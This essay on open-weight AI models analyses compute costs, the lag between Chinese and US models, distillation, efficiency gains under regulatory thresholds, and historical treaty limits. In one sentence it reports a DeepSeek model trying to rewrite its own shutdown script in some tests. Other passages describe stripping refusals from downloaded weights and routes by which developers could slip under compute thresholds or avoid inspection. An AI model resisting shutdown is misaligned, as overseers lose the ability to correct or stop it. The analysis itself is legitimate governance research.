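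The sharpest disagreement about the gap between Chinese and American models was over Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to something like weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months, and at least four. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the newest closed models at hacking. Fedasiuk's claim rests partly on K3's lead in a public ranking for front-end web code, which is a narrow skill.

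Open models have still become far more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

A lag in months is also a poor guide to the effect of steep costs. All of these figures give the time since the frontier was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. If the frontier slowed to 7 index points a year, the same 8-point gap would be 14 months of progress instead of 7, although open models would be no worse relative to closed ones. A growing lag in months could therefore mean that the frontier has slowed,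 not that open models are failing.

### From the data centre to the desktop

Published weights are useful only to people who can run them. The biggest Chinese open models have a trillion parameters or more. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up at least a terabyte, about 30 times the memory of the best consumer graphics card. A business can rent enough chips to run them, but a hobbyist needs a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer card matched the frontier within a year. So a new ability has typically taken about half a year to appear in an open model and up to a year to reach a home computer.

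The falling cost of training helps open developers too. In March 2024, CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability was falling about a thousandfold every five years, or fourfold a year. Pilz and colleagues describe a case that roughly fits this estimate. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which is a 3.2-fold fall each year.

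Current rates are close to CNAS's estimate or somewhat slower, depending on the figures used for algorithmic progress. The 3.9-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume comes to about 900-fold over five years. Patel and Han's slower rate, combined with the usual improvement in chips, gives about 130-fold. In the steep case, where g falls to 2, five years of progress would cut the cost 32-fold.

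Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check of CNAS's assumption. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24 and scored seven points higher on the index. Training compute therefore fell sixfold in 21 months, or 2.9-fold a year before counting cheaper chips, which is slightly faster than CNAS had assumed. CNAS also warned that capabilities would spread more slowly if algorithmic progress slowed or developers stopped sharing their methods, and the leading companies have since become much more secretive.

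### Why give away an expensive model?

A developer has already paid for training by the time it decides whether to publish a model. If it publishes, it gives up future sales, because other companies can then run the model and undercut its prices. Training cost matters earlier, when the developer decides whether a model it plans to give away is worth making.

So far that decision has been fairly cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026. At the prices used earlier, that is about $8 million of compute. Its estimates for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out the month before, are lower still. All three are below even the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. These figures give only a rough idea of the total cost because they cover just the final training run, and Chinese developers such as Z.ai and MiniMax spend much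 more on experiments than on final runs.

If open developers had to follow the frontier through three more capability steps, the cost of that $8 million run would rise to $125 million on roughly the current trend (k = 10, g = 4), about $1 billion if efficiency progress slowed, and $3.4 billion if returns to scale worsened. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI.

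The benefits of publishing a model's weights don't automatically grow with the cost of training it. Moonshot published K3's weights partly because it was short of chips. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Open weights also attract customers who don't want to send their data to a Chinese company. These are good reasons to give away a model that cost $8 million to train, but a company that had spent $1 billion would want some of the revenue that other hosts were collecting.

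Some developers of open-weight models may already be moving toward charging for commercial use. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's view that Chinese developers could charge cloud platforms for hosting their models. Anyone could still download the weights, but a large company selling access to them would owe the developer a fee. The fees would pay for more training without closing the models completely, provided the developer could enforce its licence against cloud companies in other countries.

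Steep costs would also bring open models more customers. The head of the software company Kong told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive", and Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models could do many routine tasks for up to 50 times less (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). But this price advantage shrinks as open models get bigger. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce cites an average cost of $0.95 per task for Kimi K3, which is well below the $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 but only slightly below the $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

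A company that makes its money from something other than models can afford to give more away. Nvidia gains when people run any AI model, because running models takes chips. If a company sold $200 billion of chips a year and kept half as profit, a free model that raised sales by 1% would be worth $1 billion a year to it. In December 2025, Nvidia released the first of its Nemotron 3 models, along with much of the training data. Higher training costs would weaken Nvidia's motive less than Moonshot's, provided that the models kept customers from switching to other chips.

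### Who is still publishing?

Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the leading open models nearly always came from Meta until 2025, and have come from China since. In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open AI was "the path forward", partly because outside developers would improve Meta's models. But in April 2026, Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own service, though Epoch AI noted that the company planned to publish open versions eventually.

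The Chinese companies have moved in different directions. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the most popular open ones, has moved towards closed releases and sold Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish their best models. Investors are paying for much of this. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, and by mid-July it was worth $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. It could then raise $1 billion by selling less than 2% of the company, so even a steep rise in training costs wouldn't stop it while investors stayed this enthusiastic.

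Public money is much scarcer. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models, data and methods. That would cover the $125 million run in the example, but only 15% of the $1 billion one. The following month, Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. It took about as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5 but was well behind the leading open models. A modest public budget can pay for the compute for a run of that size, but so far it has not covered the experiments and staff needed to make the model competitive.

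The Chinese state supports openness but hasn't promised to keep supporting it. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping said that China must encourage open source and called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing gives the two aims equal weight and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

Safety concerns may stop developers from releasing some models' weights before cost does. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for releasing a model's weights and for offering the model online. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. A model that is weaker than the best existing open model only needs to pass the usual safety tests. One that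 matches or exceeds the best open model also needs further analysis and a committee's approval. If a model matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish it only with evidence of a clear margin of safety.

Because these levels are relative, a model's classification depends on what other companies have done. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's next one may drop to the lowest level without being any safer. But if the frontier slowed and DeepSeek caught up, its models would move into the strictest level, so the policy would restrict publication most when open models could finally match closed ones. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) says the company remains committed to open weights, but nobody outside it can yet tell how strictly it will apply the rules.

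### Copying from the leaders

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is one reason developers with far less compute have stayed within months of the frontier. They pay only for the answers, because the leader has already paid for the trial and error needed to produce good ones.

Distillation takes little data. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a good closed model, that much text would cost $60,000. Smaller copies perform worse, however. R1 has 37 billion active parameters and scored 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

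In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it said had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone could have got 100 billion tokens, 25 times what the R1 example required. Anthropic's allegations are those of an injured party, and they don't show how much the data improved anyone's model. Google has made similar complaints, including that one actor sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to work out how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East.

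Epoch AI's estimate that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold fits the measured lag quite well. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes up a factor of three, the follower is still 3.3-fold behind. Leaders' effective compute has been growing about twelvefold a year, so a 3.3-fold gap amounts to a lag of about six months.

Distillation doesn't transfer everything, and a developer still needs its own reinforcement learning to make a model reliable at long tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at ordinary coding. That would make sense if closed models refuse dangerous requests, because developers distilling from them would have no answers to train on. The closed models' safeguards would then protect against copying of dangerous capabilities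 as well as direct misuse.

Leaders can also block suspicious accounts, show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, or sell their best model only to selected customers. Each of these defences makes the product worse or the market smaller, so companies use them sparingly. If each new capability cost billions, a leader would lose more from being copied and would have more reason to accept a worse product or a smaller market. Distillation is cheapest for followers when leaders sell to everyone, which steep costs would make less likely.

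### If open models fall behind

Whether steep costs leave open models behind depends on whether the leading developers keep paying for further gains. If they do, followers have to find the money too. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That quarter's spending was about 95 times Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025.

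Suppose efficiency progress slows (k = 10, g = 2), the leaders take one step a year, and the followers' budgets only double each year, as Z.ai's revenue has. The leaders' budgets would grow fivefold each year, so the gap in compute would widen 2.5-fold a year. If the followers started with the same 3.3-fold disadvantage, their lag would grow from six months to about 21 months after three years. If returns to scale worsened instead, the lag would reach about 18 months.

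A longer lag would give defenders more time. Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread the critical period in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Suppose software makers need four months to find and repair flaws in their software using the newest closed model, and hospitals need another eight to install the repairs. With a six-month lag, attackers get an equivalent open model halfway through this work. With a 21-month lag, the hospitals finish nine months before attackers get the model. The extra time helps only if the leader tells defenders what it has found and gives them access to its model.

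It also does nothing about attacks that open models can already carry out. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The published fix reveals where the flaw is, so the attacker doesn't need a better model than the defender's. Open models were also much cheaper in AISI's tests. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could try about 45 targets with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

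Some defenders would also lose out. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If open models were two years behind, an organisation in the same position would need a frontier developer's cooperation, even though that developer's model might be the one attacking it. Anyone who needed frontier performance would depend on the two or three companies still selling it. Users of open models would have older technology, but no supplier could withdraw it or raise its price.

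### If open models catch up

If the leaders decided the next step wasn't worth the money and froze their budgets, followers could catch up. A follower that doubled its budget every year would close a 3.3-fold gap in under two years on paper, but it would take longer in practice because distillation helps less as the follower approaches the model it is copying. Closing the full tenfold gap in compute would take just over three years. The follower would also know roughly how much it had to spend, unlike one chasing a moving frontier.

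Defenders would then have no stronger model to help them find flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues suggest that they could rely on quantity instead, because companies with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model. That could work for searching software for flaws, but it works less well where attack is inherently easier than defence. For example, a model that is good at predicting which chemicals are poisonous may not be able to find an antidote. However, slower progress at the frontier would produce fewer new dangers, so defenders would have years to prepare for the ones they already knew about.

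Safeguards on closed models would lose most of their value, because anyone they blocked could use an open model that was just as good. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop attacks on software when the request was presented as a technical task. Users who run the model themselves can remove the refusals it does make. People who download a model's weights also don't get the provider's guardrails. According to ChinaTechNews, the research group Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without those guardrails and 12% with them.

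Regulators would have fewer places to intervene. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models leaves out open ones, and regulating developers wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Chinese companies and the Chinese government would decide whether to publish the strongest open models, and that decision would be the last point at which anyone could prevent misuse.

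Customers would have more choice than in a market with two closed suppliers, since dozens of companies could host the same model and compete on price. But customers would depend on a few developers for new versions. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). If Beijing restricted publication, foreign users could keep running the models they had, which would gradually go out of date. In a slow-moving field that might take several years, long enough for another government or a company like Nvidia to pay for a replacement.

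## Would costly compute push developers towards efficiency gains that escape the rules?

Developers who can't afford more compute can look for ways to need less of it. If they succeed, they also need less of what governments measure or limit through thresholds, chip controls and treaties. Economists have studied this kind of response for almost a century, mostly in other industries.

### When an input gets more expensive

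John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input to production becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If wages rise, for example, companies put more effort into labour-saving machines. Economists call this induced innovation.

In *Directed Technical Change*, Daron Acemoglu describes two effects that influence which inputs inventors try to improve. The price effect draws them towards scarce inputs, while the market size effect draws them towards abundant ones, because improving an input is worth more when people use a lot of it. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace another. If researchers are a poor substitute for chips, a chip shortage leads to more work on getting the most out of each chip.

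A method that cuts training compute by 20% would save $100 million for a company planning a $500 million run, but only $1 million for one planning a $5 million run. If finding the method costs $10 million, only the bigger company has a financial reason to look for it, even if the smaller one has a worse shortage of chips.

Worse returns to scale wouldn't always strengthen developers' motive to seek efficiency gains. Doubling algorithmic efficiency is like doubling compute, so it meets the same diminishing returns. It cuts reducible loss by 10% if α = 0.155, but by only 7% if α falls to 0.105. Developers might also respond to worse returns by shrinking their training budgets, so a new method would save them less money. The financial motive grows most if they keep scaling and their bills rise.

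Energy provides a good test of the theory. *Lessons From Patents* (2003) summarises Popp's work comparing American energy patents with energy prices. Inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975, as the first oil crisis drove prices up. Across 11 energy technologies, a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised their share of all patents by about 3.5%, and more than half of the effect came within five years. If research on saving compute responded equally strongly, a tenfold rise in the price of compute would increase that research about 2.3-fold.

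But patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, even though energy prices kept rising until 1981. Later patents also seem to have been less useful to subsequent inventors, who were less likely to cite them, so Popp concludes that research had run into diminishing returns. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (1999), Popp adds that part of the first wave probably consisted of existing ideas that companies took "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. Expensive compute might likewise produce a few years of rapid efficiency gains, many of them from methods researchers already know.

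### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a developer doing more with less compute. DeepSeek (2024) reports training it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. By the usual formula, the training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones.

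The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 covers only the final training. DeepSeek notes that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the cost of training a model from the company's R1 series, whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate. The last stage of V3's training cost only $10,000 by this accounting, partly because the R1-series model had already been trained to produce that reasoning.

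Most of the saving in FLOP came from a "mixture of experts". This design divides much of the model into specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put its training compute at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the Llama model took 11 times as many chip-hours on better chips and performed no better.

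Other methods kept the number of operations the same but made each one cheaper or faster. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. It also had chips exchange data while they calculated. Otherwise, they would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. A third method compressed V3's working memory of earlier text to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. This mainly makes V3 cheaper to run.

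All of this was consistent with the scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Lu describes V3 as a response to the pressure of scaling rather than an exception to it.

### Did export controls cause the savings?

Nvidia made the H800 to comply with the American export controls of October 2022. It reduced the speed at which the chips exchange data from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, but kept their speed of calculation. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek describe designing the V3 model around such constraints. For example, V3 sends each token to parts of the model on at most four groups of eight chips, which reduces traffic on the slow links between groups.

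DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) credits outside constraints with encouraging innovation. On this view, export controls partly defeat themselves by pushing the restricted country to find ways to use fewer chips.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) disputes the idea that scarce compute leads to more efficient methods. American companies with plenty of chips also work constantly on efficiency, and a shortage limits the experiments that lead to new methods. If less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. DeepSeek had also built a cluster of 10,000 older Nvidia chips before the export controls began, and the H800 was nearly as good as the chip it replaced. Under the stricter rules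 of 2023, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which RAND rates as 6.7 times worse at computation.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that American companies already knew some of DeepSeek's methods, while others were breakthroughs. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress there was some merit in the claim that export controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but that DeepSeek's V3 model didn't show developers could do without large numbers of advanced chips.

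The evidence best supports a narrow version of the claim. Weak chips clearly influenced how V3 moves data. But the largest reduction in its FLOP count came from mixtures of experts, which Google researchers were using in language models by 2017, five years before the controls. V3's saving over GPT-4, described earlier, was also roughly on trend. If scarcity had caused a great deal of extra innovation, the saving should have been larger.

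### Saving money, saving chips or avoiding a law

V3's methods would appeal equally to a company that wanted to save money and to one that couldn't get good chips, so the methods alone can't show which motive mattered more.

A legal threshold creates a narrower incentive because it is measured in operations. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, and letting chips communicate while they calculate doesn't change the count. Of V3's main methods, only the mixture of experts greatly reduced the number of operations that count towards the threshold. A model that used 405 billion parameters for every token would have needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same text, well above the European threshold.

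A developer trying to avoid a threshold would focus on methods like this. It might also move work out of the final training run, for example by spending more on experiments or by training on another model's answers.

DeepSeek's V3 and Anthropic's recent models are weak evidence that developers pursue efficiency to escape regulation. DeepSeek attributes V3's design to cost and hardware. Anthropic wants a lower threshold that would cover more of its models, which a company trying to avoid the law would be unlikely to request.

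The H800 is better evidence that companies design products to fit a legal limit, although it concerns chips rather than training. Popp found a similar effect on inventions for pollution control. American rules once required most new coal power plants to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Inventors made the equipment cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because nobody gained from exceeding 90%. After 1990, tradable permits gave power companies a reason to remove more, and new equipment began to reach 95%. A fixed legal threshold can therefore influence what inventors work on as well as how they report the results.

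For now, the financial motive to save training compute should be much stronger than the legal one. If compliance costs $2 million per model, as in the earlier example, a developer could save at most $2 million by staying below the threshold. Cutting the compute for a $139 million run by 30% would save $42 million. The legal motive would be stronger for a company that particularly disliked publishing safety reports, and stronger still under a ban. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, nobody could lawfully use more compute, so better methods would be the only lawful way to train a better model.

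A cluster of training runs just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would be good evidence that developers were avoiding the thresholds. Outside estimates are too rough to reveal such a cluster, because a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP could easily look like 2 × 10^26. Regulators would need the developers' own totals, including those for runs just below the thresholds.

A developer's motive for using less compute doesn't affect whether a law covers a particular model, but it does affect what happens when legislators change the threshold. Lowering the threshold tenfold will catch many models that now fall below it if developers are economising to save money, but if they are trying to avoid the law, some of them will redesign their next models to stay under the new threshold.

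### Can better methods replace bigger runs?

If many of the best methods work only in large runs, a developer can't save compute indefinitely by staying small. Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and training text a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together a factor of only 2.6. The first two changes help more as runs get larger, and together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

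The extrapolation falls short of the 22,000-fold gain it is meant to explain by a factor of 6.5, and small errors in the measured exponents would change the result considerably. It may also understate how much scale matters. It treats mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10^20. Both studies found that the gain grew with compute, though they disagree about its size.

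Such methods make the speed of progress hard to define. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains ever-larger transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. The developer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to the older LSTM design, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. But its models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that measure its yearly progress is zero. A steady historical trend measured against an old design may therefore be a poor guide to what happens once training runs stop growing.

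Forethought used figures from the same research to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved if compute budgets had stayed constant. With growing budgets, efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the transformer.

Davidson thinks AI companies' own estimates contain much less of this bias, and gives another example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the bigger budget, the company should test the 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at a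 constant budget.

The table shows how much these differences matter when training runs can't grow. The last column applies each rate to the largest run that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would permit.

| Yearly efficiency gain with constant training compute | Wait for a tenfold gain | Compute needed today to match a 10^24 FLOP run five years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (the usual estimate) | 2.1 years | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
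| 2.5-fold (Davidson's example) | 2.5 years | 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1.9-fold (Forethought, at 10^18 FLOP) | 3.6 years | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1.35-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, around 10^16 FLOP) | 7.7 years | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training would last longer than its supporters assume, and that there would be less need for a treaty to restrict algorithmic research. Davidson's argument weakens this conclusion for the first year or two after budgets stop growing. It is less informative about the fifth year, because the yearly measurements it relies on come from companies whose budgets were still rising. If companies keep discovering new methods through larger training runs, one with a constant budget might do well at first and then run out of ideas.

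### The compute needed to find better methods

Research into methods for saving compute also uses a good deal of compute. Before training V3, DeepSeek tested one such method, 8-bit arithmetic, by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and comparing the results with 16-bit training. The larger model was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion parameters at a time, so each run of it took roughly 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Together, its 8-bit and 16-bit runs used about 8% as much compute as V3's final training run.

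In 2025, Peter Barnett estimated the compute needed to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. He found that developers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. But among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount required doubled each year. A strict limit on research compute would therefore have blocked some of the more demanding innovations but still allowed many others.

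Counting innovations can be misleading, however, because a few account for most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues point out that small experiments can miss the most important ones, which may even do harm at that scale. They also found that small improvements overlap. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A laboratory with a few chips can find many modest savings, but it may not know which idea will make a frontier run much more efficient, or whether ten small savings will still work when combined.

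Large developers therefore have an advantage in finding efficiency gains as well as in using them. Forethought adds that large experiments make good ideas easier to recognise. A badly built transformer might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the difference would still be obvious in a comparison at today's scale. For this reason, Forethought doubts the feasibility of proposals for governments to let training runs keep growing while holding back algorithmic progress.

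If returns to scale worsened until a frontier run ten times larger was no longer worth the money, a company could use those chips for experiments instead. Algorithmic progress might then speed up even though training runs had stopped growing. If compute itself became scarce, companies would have to cut experiments, training or service to customers, and research could slow when they most needed new methods.

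### AI systems that do the research

AI could relieve the shortage of researchers, but it could not directly relieve the shortage of chips for experiments. Developers already use AI to write code for new AI systems and to run experiments that improve them, according to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If the intelligence feedback loop described earlier kept accelerating without more chips, the result would be a "software intelligence explosion".

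Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this loop by holding compute for experiments constant while research labour grows in proportion to software quality. The fixed compute limits how much the extra labour can add. If labour and experiments count equally, so that research output is the square root of their product, ten times the labour with the same experiments gives 3.2 times the output. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing and the chips are already fully occupied, ten times the labour adds no output.

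Efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. But this helps less if the important test is whether an idea works at frontier scale. A company could use AI researchers to generate thousands of ideas but have enough compute to try only a few in large runs. The AI researchers would also take up some of the chips needed for experiments.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on what Davidson calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In the simplest models, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. If research inputs grow 2.5-fold a year, a 3.3-fold yearly gain in efficiency gives an r of 1.3, but the corrected 2.5-fold gain gives exactly 1. Davidson expects the correction to be too small to prevent an explosion, and that may be right if r is well above 1. If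 r is close to 1, even a small correction could determine whether progress speeds up or fades.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says that experts disagree "wildly" about what a million AI researchers better than the best humans would achieve. Steep costs make the answer more important to governance. If the AI researchers are held back by the compute they need for experiments, officials can still get some idea of how fast a company can improve its models by counting its chips. If they aren't, a company could make years of progress with chips it already owns, without a training run large enough to cross a new threshold.

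### A sudden jump after a plateau

A period of expensive, slow progress could end abruptly. Gundlach and colleagues present evidence that algorithmic progress has consisted of long stretches of small improvements with an occasional large advance. If such an advance came after several years of slow progress, companies could use it on all the chips they had bought in the meantime.

Efficiency gains would help small developers through the access effect, but the performance effect would let owners of large numbers of advanced chips build something new. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek what the headlines miss* made this point about V3, saying people should be glad DeepSeek trained it on 2,000 H800s and not on 200,000 of Nvidia's latest chips.

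Suppose a company has kept its training runs at 10^26 FLOP because larger ones brought too little improvement. Each run takes 29,000 of the chips in the earlier examples for 100 days. Demand from customers has grown, and the company now has a million chips, nearly all running existing models. Its researchers then find a method that makes training three times as efficient at 10^26 FLOP and five times as efficient at 10^27. The company moves 290,000 chips to training and completes a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. This run has fifty times the effective compute of the earlier ones, an increase that would take about 19 months at the recent rate of growth.

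A longer delay in finding a better algorithm could make the resulting jump larger. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that would triple efficiency if found today, but might increase it a hundredfold if found later and used in much larger runs. Long delays are less likely if companies also use their growing stock of chips for large experiments, which make good methods easier to find. The danger is greatest when companies accumulate chips to serve customers and give researchers few of them.

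OpenAI may have gone through a mild version of this in 2026, if gw is right that it solved its pretraining problem when it already had a large stock of chips available. The improvement in its test scores accelerated much less than the fall in its loss, so a jump in training efficiency can produce a much smaller jump in capability.

The company in the example would face some practical limits. Moving 290,000 chips for 100 days would mean giving up computing capacity worth about $1.4 billion at the usual rental price, and some customers would notice the shortage. The new model would also need reinforcement learning and testing before release, which might add months, but the company could do most of this work in private.

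Inspectors watching from outside would see few changes, because the buildings, chips and power connections would already be there. The whole training run could happen between two of California's yearly reviews of its legal definitions.

A treaty could go out of date just as quickly. In the earlier example, a secret project able to use 10^25 FLOP had to wait 2.1 years before it could train a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today. If someone published a method that made training three times as efficient at that scale, the wait would immediately fall to 1.1 years. Governments that had planned a two-year pause assuming slow, steady progress would have about half the time they expected.

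## Have limits on size or power held in other fields as technology improved?

When officials can't measure what worries them, they often limit something they can measure, such as the weight of a ship or the speed of a computer. Compute thresholds are a new use of this old method. Some earlier limits lasted for decades, while others were out of date within months. The five limits discussed here failed or survived for different reasons. They aren't a representative sample, because people write more about limits that caused trouble.

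### Warships and their weight

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning enormous new battleships that they could hardly afford. They signed the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty, partly "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament".

The treaty limited displacement, which is a ship's weight. A heavier ship could carry bigger guns, thicker armour and stronger engines, and foreign navies could estimate its weight from its size. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches, and each country had a limit on the total weight of its battleships. The countries also had to define weight, and they agreed to include a ship's crew, ammunition and stores but not its fuel, so that a navy with distant colonies wouldn't be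 penalized for needing bigger fuel tanks.

Designers then looked for ways to save weight. Britain put all nine main guns of HMS *Nelson* in front of the bridge so that a shorter stretch of heavy armour could protect them. Other navies used welding and lighter engines. Battleships improved under the limit, but slowly. *Nelson* entered service in 1927 and could make about 23 knots. The American *North Carolina*, subject to the same nominal limit, entered service in 1941 with as many 16-inch guns and could make about 28 knots.

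The limit on cruisers worked less well. The negotiators couldn't agree on how many each country could have, so they only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. According to the history blog Naval Gazing (2018), they took these figures from a large British class, and navies soon adopted them as the standard. A country that built smaller cruisers risked meeting bigger ones. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire but couldn't afford that many of the maximum size. Britain asked for lower limits at Geneva in 1927, where the talks failed, and again at London in 1930. The London treaty finally limited the total weight of American, British and Japanese cruisers, with separate totals for those with larger and smaller guns.

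The treaty normally limited aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons, but it let each country build two of up to 33,000 tons and convert ships it would otherwise have to scrap (official British text from the foreign ministry, FCDO, 1924). The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and listed each at 33,000 tons. This left out about 3,000 more tons, which it justified under a separate clause on protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack.

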